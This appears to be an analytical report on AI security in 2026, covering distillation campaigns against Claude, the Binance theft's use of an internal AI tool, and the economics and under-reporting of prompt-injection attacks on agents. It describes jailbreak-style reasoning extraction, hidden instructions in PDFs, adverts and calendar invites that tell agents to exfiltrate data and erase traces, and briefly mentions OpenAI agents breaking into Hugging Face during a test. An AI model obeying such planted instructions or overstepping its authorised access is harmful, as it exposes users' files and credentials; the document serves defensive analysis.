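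According to Mitchell, by September Google was regularly seeing such campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts across text, images, audio and video. That is a thousand times the size of the February example, but Google chose that example to illustrate a method, and it may not have been the largest campaign at the time.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It has high confidence that Chinese AI companies ran the following campaigns against Claude. An exchange is one request and its answer.

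| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

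Because the periods differ so much in length, daily averages are a fairer comparison than totals. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each request contained the same instruction telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, rather than to get new answers to copy.

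An attacker can collect ordinary answers without deceiving the model, but often has to deceive it to obtain reasoning that the provider tries to hide. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Being able to test techniques and keep those that work is also the advantage that an adaptive attacker has over a site owner who plants a fixed text.

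The accounts came largely from the resale market. Anthropic found that proxy services opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and often used API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Resellers can also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts and used them.

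According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. The forwarded material included working passwords and companies' internal documents. Google argues that distillation doesn't usually put average users at risk, because the service they use stays confidential and keeps working. That is reasonable for people who deal directly with the provider, but it doesn't cover customers whose requests are secretly forwarded.

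### Attack or breach of terms

Neither accusing company objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate training method, and Google offers it to its cloud customers. The two companies' descriptions of unauthorised distillation differ somewhat.

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes unauthorised distillation as both intellectual property theft and a violation of Google's terms of service, and notes that someone with legitimate access to the model can do it. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, and says fraud typically makes them possible.

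It makes sense to judge how someone gained access to a model separately from whether they copied its outputs. Using a stolen card or key is theft whatever the thief does with the model. A company that pays for its own account and trains on the answers may have broken a contract, but this is hardly an attack, since the provider is paid and its system works as intended. By that standard, many of the campaigns in Anthropic's report involved attacks, though the 151 million exchanges should not be counted as separate attacks.

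The evidence also comes from companies that compete with the accused and hold the relevant logs. Anthropic's account of the campaigns includes no reply from the companies it names. The reported number of exchanges is probably reliable, because a provider can count requests to its own model. Identifying the customer behind a chain of proxies takes more judgment, and outsiders can't easily check the result.

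### Costs and returns compared with hijacking an agent

Stolen AI access sells for far less than it costs the victim. At Poison Claude's rates of 5% to 15% of the official price, $25,000 of stolen usage would bring a reseller $1,250 to $3,750. This can still be profitable because the seller's costs are low when the AI company provides the service and the victim pays for it. Criminals also sell software that automatically checks whether stolen tokens still work, so a thief can test thousands of them.

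Hijacking an agent is also cheap to start, since adverts that Proofpoint found offer a tool for rent at about $150 a month. The return is much harder to predict, because the attacker may not know whether the victim's agent will follow the planted text or can reach anything worth stealing. Still, one success could be worth far more than a stolen AI key, for example if the agent can reach a company's payment system. Stolen AI access has advertised prices, but nobody has published comparable figures for what criminals earn from hijacked agents.

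Buyers who use distillation want a better model rather than quick cash. Anthropic argues that distillation gives a competitor new abilities for a fraction of the cost of developing them. In its own research, Anthropic got significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaigns therefore probably produced a real benefit, but the research doesn't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

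The trade in stolen keys could also make agents more attractive targets, since many hold keys that thieves can now easily sell. The malicious skill containing instructions for an agent to send access keys to an outside address was an attempt at this kind of theft. For now, though, an infostealer can take the same keys from the same computer without any action by the agent.

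## The Binance theft and other large incidents involving AI

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. This is the largest known loss in an attack that used the victim's own AI tool. The tool played a part in only one step of the attack, and the public knows little about that step, which limits how far the theft counts against the claim that large attacks on AI agents are rare.

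Binance (2026) published its initial findings five days after the theft. The company says the investigation is ongoing and will be independently reviewed. It is keeping some technical details confidential so that other attackers can't use them.

### From a search advert to the wallets

The preparation began in June, when an engineer who worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets searched for a popular AI coding tool. To install it, the engineer downloaded Homebrew, a program that installs other software, but attackers had tampered with the copy. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the incident, who said the malicious copy appeared above the real one in the search results because it was in an advert. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew what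 the engineer, whom Binance calls Engineer A, was responsible for and who else was on the wallet team.

In September they approached Engineer B, whose profile on a job-hunting site mentioned Binance. A supposed project director arranged interviews at a company that did not exist. The first was a live video call with someone posing as an HR representative, who shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. The second took place in a chat app, and near the end the interviewer told Engineer B to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. Setting up the assignment ran hidden code that replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version, according to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026). The attackers could then send commands to the computer without being detected by its security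 software.

On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used it to compromise the computers of Engineer A and another wallet engineer, C. They found a token on Engineer A's computer for deploying containers, which are packages of software ready to run on a company's servers. Nine days later they logged on to Engineer C's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. A signature makes a cryptocurrency transfer valid, so the attackers could move money without going through the normal withdrawal process.

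Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers. Transfers of other currencies followed, including 18,270 bitcoin. The attackers also used a feature of the Ethereum network that lets an account authorise a program to act for it. These authorisations stayed valid after Binance suspended withdrawals. No single private key controlled the wallet, so the company had to develop a special procedure to cancel them. The last unauthorised transfer went through nearly four hours after the first. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion affected, and Binance is covering its customers' losses.

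Two days after the theft, the FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group known as TraderTraitor. The FBI's statement, which Radcliffe quotes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, attributes the theft to North Korea without qualification. North Korea denies the accusation. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI also blames the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO, another crypto company, in April 2026. The fake interview is also consistent with the FBI's attribution, since experts have warned for years that North Korean hackers use that trick.

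The attribution is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it by following the stolen money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, says in the same article that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers. If so, anyone tracing the later transactions learns more about the launderers than about the thieves.

### The AI tool's part in the theft

Muncaster and AsiaOne each describe the use of the AI tool in a single sentence. Neither names the tool, explains what Binance's staff used it for or states what permissions it had, so their descriptions would fit several quite different events.

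The tool may have been able to run commands or change software on other employees' machines. If so, the attackers could have used it under Engineer B's name, and a conventional administration program with the same permissions would have worked just as well. Or the tool may only have searched internal documents, and the attackers may have used it to find a password or to learn enough to deceive Engineers A and C. They could also have planted text that the two engineers' own AI assistants later read and followed. That would have been an indirect prompt injection, but neither article mentions planted text.

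Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, so by its own account the attackers compromised an AI system. It is much less clear that the attack was specific to AI. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which could mean that the tool's permissions had been too broad. But the company says it rebuilt or replaced the systems in the attackers' path generally, so the rebuilding is only weak evidence of a particular flaw.

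Even Binance may not know everything that happened. Its *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, suggested that the attackers might have got in through one engineer's laptop, but the company later announced it had found "additional points of breach". Greig quotes Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, as saying that the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went. If the AI tool's logs survived, they could show whether the attackers gave the tool ordinary requests or had to deceive it.

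Some news reports exaggerate the role of AI. Constantin (2026) begins *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by writing that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. But in the article's chronology, they used it only to reach two developers' systems, and they attacked the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames staff who write software largely by asking an AI for it. The engineer in June wanted an AI coding tool, but the malicious download was Homebrew, which developers use to install many kinds of software. The infection helped the attackers learn about the wallet team, and an advert aimed at people looking for any other popular developer tool could have done the same.

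### How new the attack was

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the use of Binance's own AI tool was the only really new part of the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Segal is right about those five elements, which could all have worked against a company with no AI. Cybore makes a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so it has more commercial interest in fake interviews than in AI tools. If anything, this makes Segal's emphasis on the tool more credible.

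Binance also considers other parts of the attack new. It describes the interviewer's use of personal photos and videos as "more advanced and deceptive" than earlier social engineering, in a passage that Landymore quotes. It also lists an advanced method of authorising transactions, apparently the abuse of Ethereum authorisations, which Segal does not list. Having just lost billions, Binance has good reason to stress its attackers' skill, and fake interviews are a well-known technique. The authorisation method is more likely to be new, because it kept money flowing out after Binance had suspended withdrawals. The AI tool was probably the only new element that involved AI, though not the only unusual part of the attack.

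Segal also calls this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That may be true of losses on this scale, but the Nx malware had already used victims' own AI tools against them in August 2025.

There is little sign that the thieves used AI themselves. Landymore wonders whether they faked the interviewer's photos and videos with AI, but acknowledges that Binance's report doesn't make this clear. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 laundering transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. That is fast enough to look like an AI agent's work, but Greig reports that Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thinks ordinary automation with human oversight is more likely.

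### Could the theft have happened without the tool?

A similar theft could very probably have happened without the AI tool. By 20 October the attackers controlled an employee's computer, and they had known since June who worked on the wallets. They could have sent Engineers A and C malicious files from Engineer B's account, or arranged more fake interviews. If the FBI is right about who they were, they had also stolen $1.4 billion from Bybit the year before. According to Segal, nobody had publicly raised the question of a victim's AI tools in any earlier large incident.

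It is harder to say whether this particular theft would have succeeded without the AI tool. Each alternative risked discovery by a company that had already caught the June infection and says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. The attackers had been in Engineer B's computer for three to seven weeks before they reached the other two machines, and Binance dates both compromises to the day they used the AI tool. So the tool may have given them a quick and quiet route they had lacked until then. But they may have spent those weeks studying Binance's systems and had several routes to choose from.

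Other precautions would probably have done more to prevent the loss. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. If Engineer B had done so, the attackers would probably not have gained control of the work computer they used to reach the AI tool. Muncaster quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who wants tighter control over what employees can download and run but admits that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down.

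A narrower deployment permission, or a signing service that refused requests from outside the withdrawal process, might have stopped the attackers even after the AI tool helped them. Restricting the tool would have closed only one route between employees' computers. The size of the loss also depended on how much money the signing service could move, which had nothing to do with AI.

### One large loss and many victims

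The theft was enormous, but it was not a mass compromise, because the attackers went through only one company's staff, AI tool and signing service. Binance's customers don't count as separate victims, because the attackers did not have to get past any of the customers' own defences. The theft shows that hijacked AI tools have played a part in a very large loss, but it barely weakens the claim that mass compromises of agents are rare.

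A total in dollars is a poor measure of how often attacks succeed. If 6,300 companies had each lost $1 million through their AI agents, the total would be about the same, but the danger to everyone else would be far greater, because a method that works at thousands of companies will probably work at the next one. Greig reports that Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, puts the losses from suspected North Korean hacks at more than $13 billion from 2021 through 2026. That figure was published two or three days after the Binance theft, which suggests that it includes the theft. If it does, nearly half of the total came from one victim.

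Repeating the attack elsewhere would take a lot of new work. The attackers could reuse the tampered Homebrew and the fake company, but they would have to deceive another engineer, learn another organisation's systems and find another token with the right permissions. The attacks on Nx and LiteLLM took much less work per victim because a single malicious release could reach thousands of machines.

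Whether Binance built its AI tool from scratch or adapted a commercial product matters a great deal to other companies. If many companies use the same product with similar permissions, an intruder who controls an employee's computer at any of them might be able to misuse it in the same way. The intruder would still have to break into each company first, which would limit how fast such attacks could spread.

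In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. This incident doesn't belong in a count of compromised agents, because the danger came from what the agents' developer had them do or failed to prevent, not from an outsider hijacking them. Even an agent that never obeyed a stranger's instructions could cause such an incident.

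## Why mass compromises of AI agents are rarely reported

The Nx thefts did not depend on the victims' AI tools, and the Binance theft had a single victim, so neither was a mass compromise of agents in the full sense. The lack of a clearer case has four plausible explanations. Criminals may have better uses for their time, the attacks may fail too often, agents may be too varied or too well protected to exploit in large numbers, or the attacks may happen without becoming public. All four could be partly true, but they have very different implications for how safe agents are. If criminals are barely trying, for example, agents could be as vulnerable as researchers claim and still cause few known losses.

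### The origin of a reassuring statement

In May 2026 CraftedSignal, a service that distributes security alerts, published *AI Agent Data Theft via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a brief which states that no high-profile, enterprise-scale catastrophes "have been reported" as of that month. The brief is a summary of an article by Ross McKerchar for the security company Sophos, not the result of a search through incident reports. Its recommendations refer to "Pattern 1" and "Line 2", labels that make sense only in McKerchar's article.

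McKerchar wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that there had not yet been a "Challenger moment", a catastrophe that would force every company's board to discuss the risk. This is one expert's opinion, since the article cites no survey of incidents. The claim also covers only high-profile, widely understood, enterprise-scale events, so many small thefts from small firms might not count.

The brief also makes the danger sound more current than its source does. It opens by stating that attackers are using indirect prompt injection to steal sensitive information, and it lists the eight steps of such an attack without citing an actual case. McKerchar had called the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples were researchers' demonstrations.

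McKerchar's opinion is still useful. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, so it has no commercial reason to play them down, and Proofpoint, another security company, had much the same impression. But the brief and the article express the same opinion, so citing them as separate findings would count it twice.

### Deceiving people still pays

Proofpoint suggested in July 2026 that criminals have too little incentive to change their methods on a large scale while targeting people remains highly effective, though it labelled this explanation speculation. It expects more criminals to attack AI applications as these become more numerous and better developed.

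Some of what Proofpoint has seen fits this view. Criminals widely use language models in their own campaigns, so they are not slow to adopt new technology. But many of the new methods they learn are new ways to deceive people. For example, kits for device code phishing have spread. In this kind of fraud, the attacker gets into the victim's account by having the victim type a code the attacker supplied into a genuine login page.

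Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar choice of target in May. Several prominent criminals had joined forces to exploit a software flaw on a mass scale, and Google has high confidence that they used an AI model to help find it. The flaw, in a popular tool for administering computers through a web page, let an intruder with a valid password skip two-factor authentication. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and may have stopped the plan. These criminals had the skill and ambition for a mass attack, and they chose conventional software. This is only one case, but it shows that agents are just one of many targets criminals can choose.

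Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) sets out the economic theory behind this explanation. It tries to explain why most internet users seem to escape harm each year, although security advice treats a user as only as safe as the weakest link in their defences. Its answer is that someone who attacks everybody at once has to overcome the defences of the whole population. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they opened would be worth. A mass attack must be profitable on average over all its targets, including the great majority on whom it fails.

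For an attack on agents, the average profit per target can be written as

a × s × g − c

where *a* is the share of targets that have a suitable agent, *s* is the chance that the agent follows the instruction, *g* is what a success earns, and *c* is the cost of reaching one target. Suppose that one phishing email in 1,000 produces a password worth $500. Each email then earns 50 cents on average. Now suppose that 5% of the recipients have an assistant able to send out something equally valuable, and that 0.6% of those assistants would follow a hidden instruction. An email with such an instruction earns 15 cents. These numbers are invented apart from the 0.6%, which is the rate for closed models in the summarising trial, but they show how the choice could change. The hidden instruction would catch up with phishing if 17% of recipients had a suitable assistant, or if the instruction worked 2%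 of the time.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that a criminal's techniques must above all scale. Either costs must stay low as the number of targets grows, or the attacker needs an efficient way to find the worthwhile targets in a large population. Emails with hidden instructions meet the first condition, because a million messages cost little more to send than a thousand, but sorting through the stolen files and turning them into money may be much harder to scale. Some attacks on agents also meet the second condition. Tenet could list 2,388 organisations with a public Sentry key, and a criminal could probably have done the same.

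*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, also by Herley, argues that attackers who put a lot of work into each victim reach far fewer people and so must choose targets of above-average value. This works only if the value is visible from outside and concentrated in a few targets. A cryptocurrency exchange meets both conditions, which helps explain why the Binance thieves found months of preparation worthwhile. An ordinary company's mail assistant usually fails the first, because an outsider can't see what it has access to.

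Criminals can attack a reader and the reader's AI assistant with the same email, which weakens the incentive argument. A gang that already sends phishing emails could add a line of hidden instructions in white text to each one at almost no cost. In the invented example, a message that attacked both would earn 65 cents instead of 50, provided that neither attack interfered with the other. A single modest theft could pay for months of use of the tools that Proofpoint found on sale. If hidden instructions worked even occasionally, they should be turning up in ordinary phishing by now, but Proofpoint has not seen anyone use the technique regularly or on a large scale.

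The success of phishing probably explains why few criminals have specialised in attacking AI agents, but it can't explain on its own why so few add hidden instructions for agents to the phishing emails they already send. One possible reason is that hidden text makes an email easier for filters to catch, which would put their phishing income at risk. Another is that the instructions rarely work.

The economic theory also covers only people who attack for money. Whoever put the wiping instruction into Amazon Q claimed to be making a point, and spies may accept a heavy loss to get one document. Neither needs a profit, so if such attackers are holding back, it must be for other reasons.

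### Several steps that usually fail

An attack through a web page succeeds only if an agent visits the page, the model follows an instruction on it, and that instruction asks for something harmful. The figures from Khodayari and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often this would happen by chance in a billion reads of random web pages.

| Step | Rate | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read random pages | – | 1,000,000,000 |
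| The page contains a planted instruction | 8 in a million | 8,000 |
| The model follows it | 0.6% | 48 |
| The instruction seeks data | 13 of 15,387 | 0.04 |

At these rates, agents would have to read about 25 billion random pages before one theft was likely. This figure is only an illustration, not an estimate of real thefts. The 0.6% rate is based on only five successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.5%. The models in that trial had no tools, and most of the 13 texts asked only for the system's standing instructions, which suggests that 0.04 is too high. But the search for planted texts missed those with unfamiliar wording, which would make 0.04 too low.

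The last step also leaves out other kinds of harm. Including the 157 commands to delete files or databases raises the result from 0.04 to about 0.5. A count of data theft would miss payment scams like those Zscaler found.

The calculation explains why agents can browse the public web all day without a wave of thefts, but it is of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker who sends requests directly to agents. Two of the smallest numbers in the table no longer apply, because the attacker delivers the requests and writes all of them to seek data. Suppose a criminal sends 100,000 emails with a hidden request for files, and 5% of the recipients have an assistant that could comply. The request reaches 5,000 assistants, and even if only 0.6% of them comply, the expected number of thefts is 30.

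Better instructions from the attacker would raise the number further. Coding agents followed Tenet's false error reports in 85% of its controlled tests, and at that rate the same 5,000 assistants would produce 4,250 thefts. Mail assistants might well resist better than the coding agents did, but a serious attacker would probably still succeed more than 0.6% of the time.

Multiplying averages also works less well when many agents share a flaw, because their responses are not independent. If all 5,000 assistants are the same product, an instruction that works on one may work on nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding such an instruction in a given year. The average is then about 50 thefts a year, but 99 years out of 100 would have none and the other would have about 5,000. A few years without thefts are likely in that case, so they are weak evidence that the danger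 is small.

Some evidence also suggests that planted instructions are far more common where businesses use AI than on the open web. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July report by Check Point Research, part of a security company. Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. Using 1% in the table would raise the number of thefts from 0.04 to about 50.

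However, a detection is not necessarily an attack. When Nakibly and Babo checked the items on GitHub that an AI model had labelled as attacks, only about 3% were real. If Check Point's detections were no more accurate, only one or two of the 50 would be real. Its products may be much more accurate, but without their error rate we can't treat the 1% as a rate of attacks. Check Point's customers may also differ from other companies.

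Low success rates convincingly explain the lack of harm from instructions that agents come across by accident. They are a less convincing explanation for email, where attacks seem likely enough to succeed that it is unclear why more people haven't tried them.

### Differences between agents, and their defences

A method that works on one agent may fail on another, which would make a mass compromise harder. *Shattering the 99% Security Illusion* (2026) describes the Ghostcommit experiment, in which researchers hid malicious instructions in an image. Claude Code, running one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, refused the instructions in ten consecutive tests. The coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, running the same model, followed them ten times out of ten and put secret keys into a public repository. The researchers saw similar differences with Gemini and GPT-5.5.

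The difference must therefore come from the software around the model, such as its standing instructions or the way it presents an image. An attacker who knows only which model a company uses can't predict whether the attack will work. Ten refusals don't prove that Claude Code is immune, though. An attack that worked a quarter of the time would still fail all ten times in about one of every 18 such tests.

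But a mass compromise doesn't require a method that works everywhere. One popular product is enough, and Ghostcommit worked every time on two of the three. Some methods also work on more than one product. According to *They Hacked Claude, Gemini, and Copilot (And No One Told You)*, a post by a company that sells agent security, researchers used hidden instructions to get secrets out of three companies' coding agents, Claude Code, Gemini Code Assist and GitHub Copilot. Constantin traces July's four attacks, whose targets ranged from Claude for Chrome to an agent's stored memory, to a single flaw. The same text might still not have worked on all four, since products can share a weakness but need different attacks. Variety therefore limits how far any one attack can spread, but an attack could still reach everyone who uses the most popular vulnerable product.

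Narrow permissions would be a better protection if they were common. The software developer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent's combined ability to access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. An attacker can make an agent with all three abilities steal data. A related guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, allows an agent at most two of three similar abilities. McKerchar observes that the agents people want tend to need all three, and that companies' trials have failed because the agents were too restricted to be useful.

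McKerchar also found the available safeguards poorly used in spring 2026. Most coding agents could run in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach, but users usually had to switch it on. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs for its work. In CaMeL, a stricter design from Google DeepMind, the model only proposes actions, and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to carry them out. None of the mainstream coding agents that McKerchar names had adopted it.

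VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* reports a survey of 100 technical decision-makers in which 34.7% of organisations had deployed dedicated defences against prompt injection. The rest had not bought any or couldn't confirm that they had. (A share of 34.7% is impossible with exactly 100 answers, so a few people probably skipped the question.) A company that tightly restricts its agents might reasonably do without such products, but the survey gives no reason to think that most companies are well protected.

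Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers AIRQ, a review of 100 agents in commercial use published in June. According to the article's headline, only 11% survive a single hostile document. Agents that write code or operate a computer were the most exposed. The 11% is a share of products, not users, so a larger share of users would be protected if the few robust agents were also the most popular.

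Many agents ask their user before doing anything risky. This should stop an attack even after the model has accepted the attacker's instruction, but only if the user reads the request. McKerchar warns that people who see too many requests approve them without thinking, and recommends asking only about rare, irreversible actions. Some attacks avoid the request altogether. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration by the research company Invariant Labs, in which a harmless-looking add-on changed its own description after installation. The new description misled the agent about how to use a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved, and the agent sent the user's message history to a stranger. The Nx malware started its victims' AI tools with permission requests turned off.

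Models have improved. The website vibeagentmaking reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, with the company's strongest defences. An automated attacker had 100 attempts at each test scenario and could adapt to the results. It succeeded 1% of the time, which is a good result because this test was much harder than the summarising trial, in which nobody adapted the texts. Anthropic added that no browser agent is immune. Still, an attacker who nearly always fails, even after trying a hundred variations, may well give up and go back to phishing.

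A less encouraging study by Nasr and colleagues, cited by McKerchar, tested 12 published defences and found that human attackers got past all of them. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the two tests covered different defences and people can come up with approaches that an automated attacker would not try. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI also concedes that even sophisticated defences can't guarantee that an agent will resist an attack. Anthropic tested its own product, and many companies use cheaper models or weaker settings than those it tested.

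The evidence suggests that defences are not the main reason for the lack of mass compromises, because researchers can subvert most agents without much difficulty. This makes it more likely that there have been few serious attackers. The best-defended products from the large AI companies may be an exception. They have so many users that their resistance could prevent the largest attacks, even while most other agents remain easy targets.

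### Attacks that nobody reports

Alternatively, attacks on agents may happen more often than anyone knows. Cloaking, which shows malicious text only to AI systems, may hide some of them, although Chen and colleagues found little cloaking on popular sites.

Poor records are probably a bigger problem, because without good records nobody can connect an agent's action to something it read. McKerchar points out that security software on a computer can detect that an agent ran a command but not why. It detects even less when the agent runs on another company's servers. If an attacker steals files from those servers, the investigator may find only that a valid account downloaded them. The investigator would naturally conclude that someone stole a password, and the case would be counted as an ordinary data breach.

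Attackers can also deliberately erase the evidence. One calendar invitation that Proofpoint obtained from an underground seller contains an instruction for the agent to upload data and then delete the instruction itself. If that worked, the user might never notice anything odd, and the best evidence would be gone unless the assistant's maker had kept a copy.

Even a company that knows what happened may not publish it. Laws often require a notice when personal data leaks, but not necessarily when an agent gives away source code or a business plan. A notice also doesn't have to explain how an attacker fooled an AI assistant. Veracode's *CISO Risk Intel Brief* notes that product-security reporting in the EU began on 11 September 2026. Makers of digital products now have to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are exploiting. Governments should learn more as a result, but the reports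 aren't automatically public, and they come from the makers of products rather than the companies that use them.

Many weaknesses in agents also lack a CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track a software flaw. CVE numbers suit flaws in a particular version of a program, which the maker can fix in the next version, so they are poorly suited to a model's general tendency to follow planted text. Makers also sometimes deny that there is a flaw, as Amazon did with AgentCore. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), a community that publishes guidance on AI security, listed eight incidents in its report for the first quarter of 2026, which covers 1 January to 11 April. Only one had a CVE number, so a search by CVE number would have missed the other seven.

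The OWASP GenAI Security Project's count of eight incidents in a little over three months can't be used as a rate, because the project states that its report is not meant to be exhaustive. Its report for the second quarter presents six selected cases and includes technical disclosures as well as incidents, so the drop from eight to six isn't evidence that attacks became rarer. In September the project said it had used thousands of real-world incidents to rank the risks in its 2026 Top 10 for applications built on language models. The difference between eight and thousands is mostly due to how broadly one defines an incident.

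Mass compromises of AI agents could happen several times a year without any being reported. Suppose that they happen independently of each other and that each has a 25% chance of becoming publicly known. If there were 12 a year on average, the public would learn of an average of three a year, and the chance of learning of none in a given year would be e⁻³, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, a year without reports would rule out only an average of more than about 12 a year.

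The upper limit per year is 3 divided by the chance of detection, which gives 6 for a 50% chance and 30 for a 10% chance. The evidence is also consistent with zero. The 25% figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured the chance of detection.

A mass compromise may be more likely to become public than an attack on a single victim, because more victims give it more chances to come to light. Suppose each victim has only a 1% chance of noticing the attack and making it public. An attack on one victim would almost certainly stay secret, but with 300 independent victims, there is a 95% chance that at least one would speak up. The LiteLLM attack became public quickly because a programmer looked into a crash, and the Nx attack did because the stolen data was in public view.

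That protection is weaker if all the victims lack the same information. When 300 companies use the same hosted assistant and none of them can see what it read, an attack missed by one is more likely to be missed by the others. The assistant's maker might then be the only party able to see the pattern. Discovery can also take a long time. The espionage group that Google suspects of running AI models in its victims' clouds stayed in some networks for more than a year, so many compromises from autumn 2026 could still be undiscovered.

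Under-reporting is a very good explanation for the small number of confirmed thefts from individual agents, but a weaker one for the absence of mass compromises, especially easily noticed ones that destroy files or spend money. A slow theft of documents through one widely used assistant would be the hardest kind to rule out.

### Who gains from alarm and who gains from silence

Nearly all the evidence comes from organisations with a stake in how it is presented. Security companies sell more when customers are worried, which may explain why some of them describe text on a web page as an attack, or a demonstration as a threat already in progress. Victims usually prefer to keep quiet, because admitting a compromise can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Companies that make models have reasons both to exaggerate attacks and to keep quiet about them, because they want to seem vigilant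 but also want customers to trust their agents with email and money.

The interests in raising alarm and in staying silent don't cancel out. Alarm mostly inflates the number of reported attempts and makes weaknesses look more severe, while silence reduces the number of known compromises. Together they could produce the public record that exists, with many warnings and very few known victims, however many attacks have actually succeeded.

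A statement that goes against its author's interest deserves more weight. Two examples are McKerchar's "mostly theory" and Proofpoint's admission that most reporting on prompt injection is not about real attacks. But Proofpoint's explanation suits a company known for protecting people from malicious email, since it means people are still the main target. The explanation may still be right, but figures on what criminals earn from each method would be better evidence.

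Dozens of security companies are looking for the first mass compromise of AI agents, and any that documented one would get enormous publicity, so the lack of reports is also some evidence that none has happened. Some companies may have found cases they can't discuss because a customer insisted on confidentiality. But a compromise of many organisations would probably involve several security companies and many customers, and it would be hard to keep them all quiet for long.

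## What early activity can say about later attacks

People preparing a mass compromise of AI agents may leave traces, such as scans for exposed systems or new tools on criminal forums, even if nobody has yet carried one out. These traces are informative only if they are more common before large attacks than at other times. They also have to appear early enough for defenders to act, and point to something defenders can protect. General talk about prompt injection is a poor warning sign because it has gone on since 2022 without any known mass compromise.

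### Criminal tools on sale

In July 2026, Proofpoint found tools for generating hidden instructions for AI agents on sale from about $150 a month. One sample PDF looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. VirusTotal's scanners found nothing wrong with the file, which isn't surprising because its only malicious part is a sentence. Proofpoint considers it debatable whether an agent would follow the instruction, given where it is in the file. The sellers are also trying to hide instructions as white text in the document itself.

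Their plans for web adverts could matter more. In one seller's sample advert, the text description of an image contains a hidden instruction to steal passwords from local files. Few agents will visit a scammer's own page, but an advertising network could deliver such an advert to popular sites with honest owners. An agent that reads only the main text of a page would not see the instruction.

Proofpoint calls these methods "still experimental", and an advertisement shows only that someone is offering a tool for sale. Evidence of buyers would include customer reviews, arguments over refunds, or a seller who is still in business a year later. To show that anyone uses the tools, an investigator would need to find messages made with them in real companies' email, preferably from several unrelated senders. Proof that an attack worked would require logs showing an assistant reading such a message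 and then sending out files. Proofpoint reports none of this evidence.

Other forum activity is harder to interpret. Sophos found AI access keys and an "unlimited" AI tool for sale on underground forums, where members also ask how to set up and use AI. Many discussions are about getting public models to ignore their safeguards, which helps criminals use AI as a tool but has little to do with attacking other people's agents. The beginners' questions suggest there could be a market for ready-made kits, since few of these people could design an attack themselves.

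### Spikes before new software flaws

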